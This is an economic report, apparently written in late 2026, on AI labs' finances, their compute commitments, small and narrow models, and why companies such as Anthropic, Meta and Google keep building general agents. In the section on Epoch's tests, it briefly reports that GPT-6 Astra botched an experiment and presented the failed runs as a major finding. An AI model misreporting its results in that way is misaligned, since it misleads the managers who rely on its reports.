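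*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about fourteen times the figure for a year earlier. Roughly 80% of it came from businesses that pay by usage. Revenue in the third quarter alone was $17 billion, according to Nolan, although quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%.

Anthropic has committed to spending far more than these sums. By the time of the amended filing, its commitments came to about $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic owes much of its cloud spending regardless of how much its customers use, and many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, it had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. To generate the cash for these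 commitments, the company wrote, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

Anthropic has reasons for signing such contracts. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second, and blamed the loss mainly on computing it had bought at short notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the cost of that computing at $5 billion. Long-term capacity is much cheaper, but a lab that has signed for it needs customers with a lot of work to hand over.

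Because of these computing commitments, the success of narrow models could give a lab more reason to build general agents. Suppose a lab owes $40 billion for computing next year and expects revenue of $50 billion. Its customers then move their simplest work to cheap specialist models, and its revenue falls to $35 billion. The lab still owes the $40 billion and now has idle computers, so it has a strong reason to use them for work that specialists can't do. Agents that complete whole jobs are an obvious candidate because they use many tokens and can command a higher price.

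In the short run, then, successful narrow models could make a lab more eager to sell general agents. In the longer run they could have the opposite effect, because a lab that kept missing its revenue targets would struggle to raise money or sign new contracts, and would eventually have to build less. Anthropic is far from that point, with $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

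Anthropic lists customers moving to smaller or cheaper models among its risks, and Kahn reports an explicit warning that it may have to reduce its prices. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts already reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but increased use more than made up for this, and revenue grew by $5.4 billion. Customers who switch to a smaller or cheaper model aren't necessarily choosing a specialized one, since it could be a small general-purpose model, perhaps from Anthropic itself.

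### Faster research as a motive

A lab could also use a general agent in its own research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent running models for customers. If an agent could get the same research results with 10% less computing, Anthropic would save about $970 million in six months.

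*When AI builds itself* describes how Anthropic has handed more of its model development to AI. Its staff wrote the first versions of its Claude models by hand, then copied short pieces of code from chatbots, then let coding agents edit files. Agents now run code themselves and pass hours of work to other agents. In the next stage, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop" or recursive self-improvement, AI systems would build and train their own successors. Anthropic says that it isn't there yet and that the outcome isn't inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

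The evidence of a speedup so far is easy to exaggerate. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, but that doesn't mean they do eight times as much useful research. If writing code used to take 30% of a research project's time and now takes an eighth as long, Amdahl's law implies that the whole project would be only 36% faster, because choosing experiments, waiting for computers to run them and interpreting the results would take as long as before.

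But this limit also gives the lab a reason to keep making its agents more general. Once agents write the code, most of the remaining delay comes from other work, so the lab gains most from an agent that can do that work too. AI research includes reading papers, planning, programming, managing machines and judging evidence, and these steps depend on one another. In the earlier formula, both the leftover work and *J*, the gain from joining tasks, are probably large.

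The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thinks this motive is central. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he describes closing the loop as the company's core business plan and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. This is one reader's summary of a long document, but Anthropic's research spending is consistent with it.

Drexler could reply that automated research doesn't require a general agent, since a lab could get much of the benefit from the specialized development services he proposes. Anthropic describes a less specialized approach, in which Claude, the general-purpose model it sells, would continuously improve future versions of Claude. Anthropic can therefore also sell customers an improvement made for its own researchers.

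This motive doesn't depend on whether outside customers are happy with narrow models. A bank with excellent fraud detection and a good document reader may have no use for an AI researcher, but the lab would still want one. The bank's choice matters only through the revenue that helps pay for the research.

### What investors expect

OpenAI's finances also show how far a lab can go beyond what its customers currently pay for. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up nearly 50% from the second quarter and almost triple that of a year earlier. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the increase to demand for newer models and business products. The Straits Times also mentions large price cuts and a greater focus on agents that automate customers' work.

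Yet OpenAI's losses grew along with its sales. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company "remains far off from profitability". OpenAI was nevertheless raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and had put off going public until 2027. Current customers alone can't justify that valuation, so investors must be paying for much larger profits later.

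The same is true of Anthropic, which investors valued at $1.5 trillion when it priced its shares on November 18, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Excluding stock-based pay and some charitable charges, Anthropic's third-quarter operating margin was 15%. At that quarter's pace, its operating profit would be about $10 billion a year, and the valuation is nearly 150 times that. If investors expecting only modest growth would pay 30 times annual profit, the existing business would be worth about $300 billion, and the other four-fifths of the valuation would depend on faster growth.

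Some of that growth could come from jobs as narrow as answering customers' questions, so the valuation doesn't measure how much investors expect general agents to earn. It does suggest investors expect Anthropic's models to do much more work than they do now. They also didn't seem very worried by cheaper competition. The shares sold above the expected price range even though the company had disclosed its slower growth, its operating loss and the $600 million effect of price cuts and discounts more than two weeks earlier. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion.

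Individual buyers may not have studied Anthropic's prospects very carefully. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* predicted that most institutional investors would in effect buy shares in all the big AI companies. Such investors are betting on the whole industry, and they can keep funding labs that build general agents even though, as Axios noted, some businesses were already looking for cheaper models.

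Investors also have limited direct control over Anthropic. The company must by law balance their financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can choose a majority of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders couldn't, on their own, make the company build general agents or stop building them. They influence it mostly through the share price, which affects Anthropic's cost of raising money and the value of its employees' stock.

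### Fear of rivals

Labs may feel more pressure from rivals than from shareholders. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not unilaterally slow development of the most advanced AI, because it thinks any slowdown has to be industry-wide. A company would have much less to lose by slowing down alone if it believed its customers would be content with today's models.

Suppose selling a general agent would earn a lab $1 billion a year, but building it costs $3 billion. Without competitors, the lab wouldn't build it. Now suppose a rival is building one, and the lab would lose $5 billion a year of its existing profit to that rival if it had no agent of its own. Building the agent would protect the $5 billion as well as earn the $1 billion, so the lab would build it. Even if better narrow models reduced the $1 billion to nothing, the lab would still come out $2 billion ahead.

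But narrow models could also reduce the $5 billion of profit at risk. A rival's more capable agent threatens that profit only if customers would switch to it, and customers whose narrow models already do the job well have less reason to switch. The lab would have to believe that these customers will stay satisfied. If the lab's own agent had no sales, the lab in this example would stop building it once the profit at risk fell below $3 billion.

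A rival with a general agent that speeds up AI development could also use it to make better narrow models at lower cost, and win over customers who never wanted a general agent. A lab that sold only narrow models would then have its own reason to want such an agent, so it is difficult to believe that profits from narrow models would reduce the pressure to build one.

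## Buyers who move to smaller or cheaper models

Customers who pay for a frontier model don't always need one, and some have started looking for something cheaper. Anthropic's prospectus lists such customers as a risk to the company. If enough of them moved their work to narrow models, the labs would have less money to build general agents and fewer customers for them, which would reduce the commercial pressure to build them.

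A company can cut its AI bill by switching to a small model fine-tuned for one job or to a general-purpose model from a developer that charges less. Either way, the lab that sold it the more expensive model loses revenue, but only the fine-tuned model reduces the work left for a general agent.

### Nvidia's argument for small models

Researchers at the chip company Nvidia argue that AI agents seldom need anything bigger than a small language model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), their paper, defines a small language model as one that fits on an ordinary consumer device and responds fast enough for one user. In 2025 that meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

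Buyers switch mainly because their agents use very little of what a large model can do. An agent that processes travel expenses might ask its model to find the date on a receipt, choose a spending category, and write the result in the exact format that the accounting software accepts. These requests hardly change from one receipt to the next. The agent's developers pay for a general-purpose model's broad abilities, then write long instructions to keep it within these limits. A small model trained on a single format is also less likely to answer in the wrong one, which would break the software that reads the answer.

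The researchers list small models that performed as well as much larger ones. For example, Salesforce's xLAM-2, with 8 billion parameters, was better than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling software tools. Those general-purpose models are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence of how small models compare with today's best.

The paper estimates that a model with 70 to 175 billion parameters needs 10 to 30 times as much time, energy and computation to run as one with 7 billion. The estimate doesn't cover the price customers pay. Most of the difference comes from size, since the larger models have 10 to 25 times as many parameters. However, total size matters less for models such as Kimi K2.5, which uses only 32 billion of its parameters at a time, less than five times as many as the small model. Switching from Kimi to the small model could therefore reduce computation by much less than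 a factor of ten, although Kimi still needs far more memory.

### How much of an agent small models could run

The researchers also examined three open-source agents and estimated how many of their calls to a large model a specialized small model could handle reliably. One of them, MetaGPT, imitates a software company, with roles such as product manager and engineer. Open Operator automates office workflows, and Cradle operates a computer by looking at the screen and simulating a user's actions.

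If a share *r* of the calls moves to a model that is *k* times cheaper, and all calls cost the same to begin with, the agent's running costs fall by *r* × (1 − 1/*k*). Applying this to the paper's estimates gives the following savings:

| Agent | Calls a small model could handle | Saving if it is 10 times cheaper | Saving if it is 30 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 60% | 54% | 58% |
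| Open Operator | 40% | 36% | 39% |
| Cradle | 70% | 63% | 68% |

Making the small model even cheaper saves little more, because the calls that still need the large model soon account for most of the bill. Those calls are probably also longer than average, and so cost more. If each of them cost three times as much as a replaceable call in MetaGPT, using a small model at a tenth of the price would save 30% instead of 54%. The percentages of replaceable calls are only the researchers' judgments about what each agent does, not results from running the agents with small models.

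The calls that stay with the large model involve planning, debugging and coping with unexpected changes, the abilities that make an agent general. A lab whose customers followed Nvidia's advice would sell fewer calls, but they would still depend on it for the hardest part of the job. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) similarly recommends using small models by default and falling back on large ones for difficult cases.

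Nvidia's method for making specialist models also starts with a working agent. The agent's developer records its calls, removes private information and groups the calls into recurring tasks. The developer then picks a small model for each task and fine-tunes it on the records, sometimes by training it to imitate the large model's answers. Nvidia's researchers suggest that 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough. The developer can repeat the process as new records come in.

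Training small specialist models on an agent's records is a practical way to cut costs, but it gives little reason to hope that narrow models will reduce the commercial pressure to build general agents. Somebody has to build the agent and run it on a large model before there are any records to learn from. When the agent takes on a new kind of work, the large model has to do it until there are enough examples to train a specialist.

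### Costs the small model adds

A small model can also be expensive to run if it sits idle most of the time. Suppose a shared general-purpose model keeps its machines busy 50% of the time, while one company's specialist model uses its machine only 5% of the time. The specialist's cost per call is ten times what it would be at 50% use, which cancels a tenfold saving from the model's smaller size. The company must also pay people to maintain the machines. The Nvidia researchers accept that this is a valid objection and that the answer depends on the case, though they expect better scheduling software and falling setup costs to favor small models.

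Nvidia has a commercial interest in the argument. It sells chips to companies that run large models, but it also sells graphics cards that can run small ones, publishes its own small models and makes software for serving many models at once. The paper cites examples of all these products. The researchers state in a footnote that the views are their own, and the argument doesn't depend on trusting Nvidia. They aren't trying to reduce demand for agents, and they expect lower costs to speed up agents' transformation of white-collar work, which would make general agents more common.

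### An invoice test that the premium models lost

A trial in an accounts department provides some practical evidence that buyers can do without the most capable models. Rui Yang Teo describes it in the World Economic Forum's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (2026). Teo and a co-author at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked with a global company that processes over $75 billion in supplier invoices a year. They built a system of AI agents that investigates invoice errors, fixes those it can and passes the rest to a person, then ran it with four combinations of models on the same 44 invoices, measuring accuracy, computation and time.

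The premium combination resolved 91% of the invoices without human help, a budget one resolved 95%, and a mid-priced one resolved all of them. Every failure was in identifying duplicate invoices, which required weighing five competing rules at once. The premium model gave noncommittal answers on borderline matches that a simpler model flagged.

These percentages correspond to four failures, two failures and none, which is too few to rank the models. If the premium and mid-priced combinations were equally reliable, the four failures between them would still all fall on the same combination one time in eight. Teo acknowledges the small sample and doesn't present the results as a final ranking.

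Using a cheaper model to read the documents while keeping the premium model for reasoning also backfired. This combination needed about 68% more computation per invoice because the reasoning model first had to clean up messy text. Nvidia's proposal to replace calls one at a time could run into the same problem if a cheaper early step makes later steps harder.

The researchers also compared a fixed sequence of agents with one where a supervising agent could send work back for another attempt. The supervisor added time and computation but resolved no additional invoices. This fits the earlier point that ordinary software can do much of the joining when the steps are always the same, which leaves less of *J* for a general agent.

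But the test invoices had clearly defined errors, unlike the company's hardest cases. One of its regional divisions handles 97% of invoices without human help, while another handles only 67%. The obstacles include suppliers with several bank accounts, inconsistent tax treatment and unusual credit notes. Teo thinks the ability to try again may be decisive on ambiguous cases, so a more capable or more independent agent could help more with those.

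Teo calls the winning models mid-tier and doesn't describe them as invoice specialists, so the result is better evidence for cheap models than for narrow ones. The interviews more directly support the hope that narrow models reduce the pressure to build general agents, because the company's finance leaders said they wanted an AI-assisted organization, not an autonomous one.

### General models on open-ended work

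General agents might also attract few buyers because they aren't good enough yet. The research group Epoch AI tests whether AI models are good enough by giving them its own employees' work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grading the results by hand against the standards it applies to people. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a score of 100% means that Epoch would be willing to automate the task.

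In that October round, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard.

The failures were sometimes serious. Hong and colleagues describe how GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the failed runs as a major finding about the models. A manager who missed the mistake would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the whole experiment, however good the rest of the report was.

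This is decent evidence that a general agent can't yet replace a researcher, so buyers shouldn't pay for one as if it could. But Epoch didn't compare the general models with narrow ones. The general models did best at clearly defined work such as programming and data analysis, which narrow models also do well. They struggled with open-ended judgment, where a buyer is unlikely to find a good narrow model either. A lab that could fix those failures would have something valuable to sell to customers who already use good narrow models.

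Epoch now partly automates basic chart-making with AI. It removed that task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over more tasks as the models improve, so a buyer who sensibly declines a general agent this year may decide differently next year.

The figures on abandoned projects are older. The research firm Gartner predicted in June 2025 that companies would scrap over 40% of agentic AI projects by 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value and poor risk controls. The World Economic Forum article also cites a study by MIT's Project NANDA, which found that only about one AI pilot in 20 produced rapid revenue gains, though others dispute the exact percentage. The MIT researchers blamed poor fit with existing work more than weak models.

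Gartner's figure is a forecast, not a count of canceled projects. Both sources predate the November 2025 release of Claude Opus 4.5, which Menlo Ventures considers the point when models could carry out long tasks with limited oversight. A company that scraps one agent may also buy another. Menlo's estimate of business spending on generative AI has since grown more than fivefold, so any cancellations have evidently not reduced total demand.

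### Lindy's move to DeepSeek

Lindy, a San Francisco company with about 25 employees, sells AI assistants that manage email and calendars. According to NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026), Lindy was paying Anthropic more than it paid its staff. In June 2026 Lindy's chief executive, Flo Crivello, announced that the company had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Crivello said the new model was ten times cheaper and had saved Lindy millions of dollars.

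DeepSeek's published prices make this believable. VentureBeat's *How DeepSeek's radical architecture is shattering Silicon Valley's token moat* puts V4 Pro at a seventh of the price of Claude Sonnet for the text a model reads and a seventeenth for the text it writes. A customer whose Sonnet bill was split evenly between the two would save about 90% by switching. Lindy's calculation would differ somewhat because Lindy uses an American company to host the model.

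Anthropic lost revenue when Lindy switched to DeepSeek-V4, a loss to be expected if narrow models reduce the commercial pressure to build general agents. But DeepSeek-V4 is a general-purpose model. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) reports that the V4 Flash version performs close to Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of complex coding and autonomous software work. Lindy still sells an agent and its customers still want one, so the demand for general agents didn't fall. Lower prices may even increase that demand, since a firm whose narrow models leave little work for an agent may still buy one if it is cheap enough.

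Not everyone can make Lindy's choice. Experts told NPR that Chinese models were 6 to 12 months behind the leading American ones. Jon Gordner, who runs the software startup Comment.io, said that a cheaper model wasn't worth it if his team then spent two or three more weeks fixing its mistakes. He also pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were selling subscriptions at a large discount, and said he would look at Chinese and open models if the discount ended.

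The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek* reports that Crivello would move Lindy back to Claude if Anthropic cut its prices. Ramp economist Ara Kharazian told NPR that he expected American companies to respond to the competition, and they have. OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% at the end of July, and Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at 20% less than the version it replaced.

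### How cheap rivals affect the incentive to build

Competition of this kind can still reduce the commercial pressure on a frontier lab to build general agents, because it limits how long the lab can charge a high price. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion on a better general agent and earns $1 billion a month from it until a cheap rival catches up. The lab makes a $2 billion profit if its lead lasts 12 months, but loses $4 billion if the lead lasts only 6.

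This is fairly close to the reduced pressure that some people hope for, but narrow models don't cause it. The lab loses its incentive because another company has built a general model and is selling it for less. General agents would still spread, probably faster. Instead of giving up, the lab could also aim its best models at work that cheaper ones can't do.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2. They built their test of frontier models around fields where they think such models will have the most impact, including chip design, biology, trading and AI research.

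### What it costs to switch

Changing models is often harder than changing a line of code. In October 2026 VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports that 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system during the past year while keeping the rest of the application. Among those that had:

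- 13% needed almost no extra work.
- 70% needed at least a few weeks of engineering, including 36% that needed more than a month.
- 55% found that the new model performed at least as well as the old one. The other 45% had to rework the application or went back to the original model.

VentureBeat didn't ask why companies switched or whether the new model was cheaper, and some probably switched to a more expensive one. Lindy is also much smaller than the companies in the survey, and its engineering costs may have differed from theirs.

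These costs are easy to justify when a company's AI bill is large. Suppose a switch takes $60,000 of engineering time and then cuts the bill by 90%. A company that spends $3 million a year on AI saves $225,000 a month and recovers the cost in about eight days. A company that spends $50,000 a year needs 16 months, and by then several better models will have come out. According to Ramp's data, most of the labs' revenue comes from a small number of heavy users, who also have the most reason to switch.

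Switching costs are a particular problem for specialist models. PayPal fine-tuned a small, fast model for an agent that helps people shop. According to Marshall, this improved the model's accuracy, but not enough, and the company later decided to fine-tune less. Fine-tuning takes a specialist team, and PayPal would have to repeat it for each new model. The adaptation cost *a* in the earlier break-even formula would then recur instead of being paid once.

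Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, has found a more stable use for small models. Marshall reports that it uses small tuned models for routine tasks, such as pairing freelancers with clients, and larger models for open-ended ones. This is roughly what the Nvidia researchers recommend. Upwork therefore remains a customer for general-purpose models even though its narrow ones are useful.

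### One general agent or a team of specialists

Companies can also build specialists without training separate models. They give each copy of a general-purpose model its own instructions, tools and working memory, and have a coordinating agent divide the work among the copies. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026), a guide for businesses published in October, advises many companies to abandon this design.

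A customer might receive a broken lamp, be charged twice for it and want the replacement sent to a new address. If the retailer has separate agents for returns, invoices and shipping, the coordinator has to summarize the problem for each of them and combine their answers. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026) explains that details get lost at every handover. Each department also tends to improve its own agent without anyone measuring whether the customer's whole problem gets solved.

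Anthropic recommends a single agent that loads tools and written instructions, called skills, only when it needs them. For the lamp, the agent would read the retailer's rules on returns, then those on billing and shipping, and keep the whole conversation in view. In Anthropic's comparisons at several companies, this design "frequently outperformed" teams of specialists on quality, often at lower cost and with less delay. KIberblick mentions one customer whose single agent was about twice as fast as its previous team.

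Anthropic has an obvious interest in selling one capable agent, and its guide doesn't name the customers. The guide says separate agents are useful when tasks can run in parallel, when one agent has too much information to handle, or when it struggles to choose among its tools. But companies seem to have created too many specialist agents by copying their own departments.

This is evidence against the idea that businesses will naturally prefer many specialized services. Hanson asked how efficiently work can be divided, and the lamp complaint is an example of work that doesn't divide well. But Anthropic's comparison is mostly about how to organize general-purpose models, so it doesn't refute the Nvidia researchers. A single agent could still pass a repetitive step, such as reading receipts, to a small fine-tuned model.

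Skills, which are written instructions for doing a job, may threaten narrow models more than the comparison does. They let a company adapt a general agent to a new job without collecting thousands of examples or training anything. The company can reuse the instructions with next year's model, whereas PayPal would have had to fine-tune again.

### Whether lower prices increase total use

Cheap models have gained a larger share of use than of spending. Menlo Ventures estimates that open-weight models' share of business use rose from 11% to 19% in a year, while their share of spending stayed at 4%. If buyers had paid the average price of other models for that 19%, total spending would have been nearly a fifth higher. That difference is an upper limit on the revenue more expensive competitors have lost to open-weight models, not counting losses from price cuts, because much of the extra use would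 not have happened at the higher price.

The effect of low prices on the labs also depends on how much more AI people use as a result. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in the 19th century that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places. Many people in the AI industry expect cheaper models to increase total AI use in the same way. In *There's not enough AI*, the investor Tunguz (2026) calls this effect a hallmark of the era but asks whether it might fail early.

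Economists measure how strongly use responds to price with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is *ε* and the price halves, use grows by a factor of 2^*ε* and total spending changes by a factor of 2^(*ε* − 1).

| Elasticity | Use after the price halves | Total spending after the price halves |
|---|---|---|
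| 0.8 | 1.74 times as much | 13% lower |
| 1.1 | 2.14 times as much | 7% higher |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as much | 41% higher |

Use rises in all three cases, but sellers gain revenue only if the price elasticity of demand is above one. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated this elasticity from day-to-day price differences between companies that host the same model. Their preferred estimates are just above one. Some of the measured response comes from customers switching hosts, so the elasticity for the whole market is probably lower. They conclude that the Jevons effect is unlikely to operate across the market in the short run.

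Ramp's October figures show that prices fell and use rose. If the lower prices had caused all the growth in use, the price elasticity of demand would be about 1.07. New customers and better models surely caused some of that growth, so the figures are also weak evidence for a strong Jevons effect.

But estimates based on day-to-day prices can't include products that companies design only after AI has become cheap. A company might sell an assistant that rereads a customer's whole mailbox every hour if each reading cost 5 cents, but not if it cost $5. The long-run elasticity could therefore be much higher than the short-run estimates, and agents that use a lot of tokens are among the products most likely to benefit from lower prices.

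Buyers can also spend their savings on better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of matching 2023's best performance had fallen about a thousandfold, yet the average price paid per token had hardly changed. The median capability score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, according to the later journal version, as quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. Customers evidently moved to more capable models even though the abilities they already had had become very cheap.

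This pattern weakens the hope that narrow models will reduce the pressure to build general agents, because savings on old work help pay for more capable general-purpose models. But not all buyers follow it. The 2025 study found that programmers used models close to the frontier, while people doing translation or role-play mostly used much weaker ones. It also found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar measured intelligence but had under 30% of use on OpenRouter, so price is not the only thing buyers care about.

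Prices may not keep falling, either. Tunguz cites Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying the company would spend $220 billion in 2026 and still lack the capacity to meet demand. Gordner expects the big American AI companies to raise prices as investors demand profits. Higher prices would make companies more careful about what they send to a large model and give those with thousands of similar invoices or receipts more reason to train a small one.

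## Meta and Google: narrow profits and general ambitions

Meta and Google earn most of their revenue from advertising, and they use narrow models to choose which ads billions of people see. If profitable narrow models reduced the commercial pressure to build general agents, the effect should be easy to see at these two companies.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is the simpler case because it sells little except advertising. Ads brought in 98% of its $60.8 billion in revenue for the second quarter (Meta, 2026).

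### How Meta's ranking models earn money

When somebody scrolls through Instagram, Meta runs an auction for each ad space. Its models estimate the chance of a conversion, meaning that this person does what the advertiser wants, such as buying a product. Meta multiplies that chance by the advertiser's bid and adjusts the result for the quality of the ad.

Suppose a shoe shop bids $30 for a sale and the model estimates a 0.2% chance that Ana will buy, so showing her the ad is worth 6 cents. A restaurant bids $4 for a booking, which has a 1% chance, so its ad is worth 4 cents and the shoe shop wins. A better model takes into account that Ana bought running shoes last week and puts the chance of a shoe sale at 0.05%. The shoe ad is now worth 1.5 cents and the restaurant wins. If the new estimate is right, the same space on Ana's screen produces 4 cents of value instead of 1.5. Meta can collect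 part of the gain, because advertisers who get better results can afford to bid more.

Meta chooses ads in stages. According to AdExchanger, a model called Andromeda first picks several thousand candidates from tens of millions of ads. Other models, including one called GEM, then rank the candidates. Similar models choose which posts and videos people see, which earns money indirectly because people who stay longer see more ads.

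Very small improvements are valuable at this scale. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li described the largest ranking improvement the company had ever made in a single release for Reels, Instagram's short videos. It raised the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15%. If Instagram earned half of Meta's advertising revenue and that half rose in proportion to sessions, the change would add about $45 million a quarter.

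Li also gave the latest results for the advertising models. InvestmentWiki's *Meta Platforms:Quarterly Results/2025 Q2* and PPC Land record some earlier ones:

| Quarter | What Meta improved | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | GEM | 5% more conversions on Instagram, 3% more on Facebook |
| Q2 2025 | Andromeda | About 4% more conversions on Facebook's mobile feed and Reels |
| Q4 2025 | GEM, with twice the computing hardware for training | 3.5% more clicks on Facebook |
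| Q1 2026 | A model used when Meta delivers the ad | 1.6% higher conversion rate |
| Q2 2026 | GEM and models of users' interests | 8.3% more clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook |

These are gains for advertisers, and Meta doesn't report how much revenue they bring it. It reports that it showed 14% more ads in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier and charged 12% more for each, which together explain the 27% growth in advertising revenue. The higher price alone added about $6.4 billion in the quarter. Meta attributed the price increase to better-performing ads, a stronger economy and exchange rates, without saying how much each contributed. Better recommendations also account for some of the additional ads. The models' effect on revenue is therefore probably billions of dollars a year, but nobody outside Meta can calculate it properly.

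### The superintelligence lab

Despite the profits from its narrow models, Meta was also developing general-purpose ones, and in April 2025 its Llama 4 models got a lukewarm reception. Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, recounts how Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, for advice. Wang recommended a small team of exceptional researchers and a willingness to start from scratch. Within months Meta had invested about $14 billion in Scale AI and put Wang in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

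By October 2025, Zuckerberg was telling analysts that the lab had the "highest talent density in the industry", according to PPC Land (2025). The hiring helped raise Meta's research and development costs by 67%, from $12.9 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $21.7 billion a year later. Meanwhile, Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in May 2026.

The spending on data centers and other long-lived equipment is larger still. The table combines Meta's accounts with figures from Witman and from Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*:

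| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, second quarter | $17.0 billion | $31.1 billion |
| Capital spending, third quarter | $19.4 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Capital spending, full year | $72.2 billion | $135–145 billion (forecast) |
| Free cash flow, second quarter | $8.5 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Free cash flow, third quarter | $10.6 billion | −$2.1 billion |

By the third quarter of 2026, Meta's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was slightly negative. Its capital spending was about $86 billion in the first nine months of the year. Its forecast implies another $49 billion to $59 billion in the last three months, though some of the increase pays for more expensive components rather than more computing power.

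The lab's main product is Muse, a personal agent that Meta released in the United States in September 2026. Wang's Muse finds and buys obscure teas from farms in Taiwan and Japan every week. Zuckerberg's Muse uses cameras in his gym to watch him practice martial arts and coaches him between rounds, writing its own video-processing code to do so. An agent that can do both jobs is fairly general. In October, Meta followed Muse with Muse Wonder, its first model to compete with those of the frontier labs. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) reported that Muse had 10 million users in the United States and Canada.

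### How much of the money serves advertising

Meta's accounts do not show how much of its spending supports advertising and how much supports general models. The company reports two segments, its apps and Reality Labs, which makes headsets and smart glasses. It does not report its advertising models and the Muse agent separately.

The best clue to how Meta divides its computing power comes from its July 2026 call, when Zuckerberg told an analyst that "a substantial amount" goes to training models "to be a leading lab". The rest goes to the existing business, new consumer products, tools for developers, agents for businesses and possibly renting out capacity. General models could account for well over half of the total or well under it.

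Better accounts would only partly solve the problem, because Meta now uses general-purpose models to improve its narrow ones. A language model labels the topic and tone of every public post in Instagram's main feed and Reels, and the ranking models use these labels. Meta has also started using language models to predict which ad would suit a person best, instead of scoring every ad separately. In an early test, language models that analyzed users' preferences raised one kind of conversion on Instagram by 1%.

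So a profitable narrow business can become a customer for general-purpose models. But this need doesn't explain why Meta has a superintelligence lab, since it could improve its ads with an open-weight or rented model, and it already pays other companies for AI. Similarly, Li said on the call that she expected Meta's reach to make its AI products valuable even if its models weren't the most advanced, but thought the most advanced models would open new markets. By her account, Meta is building frontier models mainly for products it doesn't yet sell much of.

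### Google's Search business

Google was in a similar position but faced competition sooner. Its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $403 billion in 2025, roughly $225 billion of it from Search and related advertising. Google also auctions ad space and uses models to predict who will click.

Google's narrow research helped create general AI. In 2017 its researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models, in a paper that tested it mainly on translation. Google then used transformers to interpret search queries. It also had conversational models, including LaMDA, but it hadn't released a general chatbot to the public when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

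The replacement effect predicts this delay. A chatbot that answers a question directly may replace a page of results with ads on it, so Google had less to gain from one than OpenAI did. Google's executives gave a different reason, that a chatbot's false answers could damage the company's reputation, and both reasons may be true. Google stopped holding back once OpenAI released ChatGPT, and announced its own chatbot within about ten weeks. In April 2023 it merged its two main AI labs into Google DeepMind, which built the Gemini models.

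Google now uses Gemini in Search to write summaries and hold conversations, and offers Gemini agents for programming and office work. Its capital spending has grown on a similar scale to Meta's. In February 2026 Alphabet expected to spend $175 billion to $185 billion that year, about twice as much as in 2025. Some of this pays for computing power that Google rents to outside customers. Alphabet's accounts group the cost of developing general AI models with other shared corporate costs, so they don't show how spending is split between narrow and general AI either.

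### AlphaFold and Isomorphic Labs

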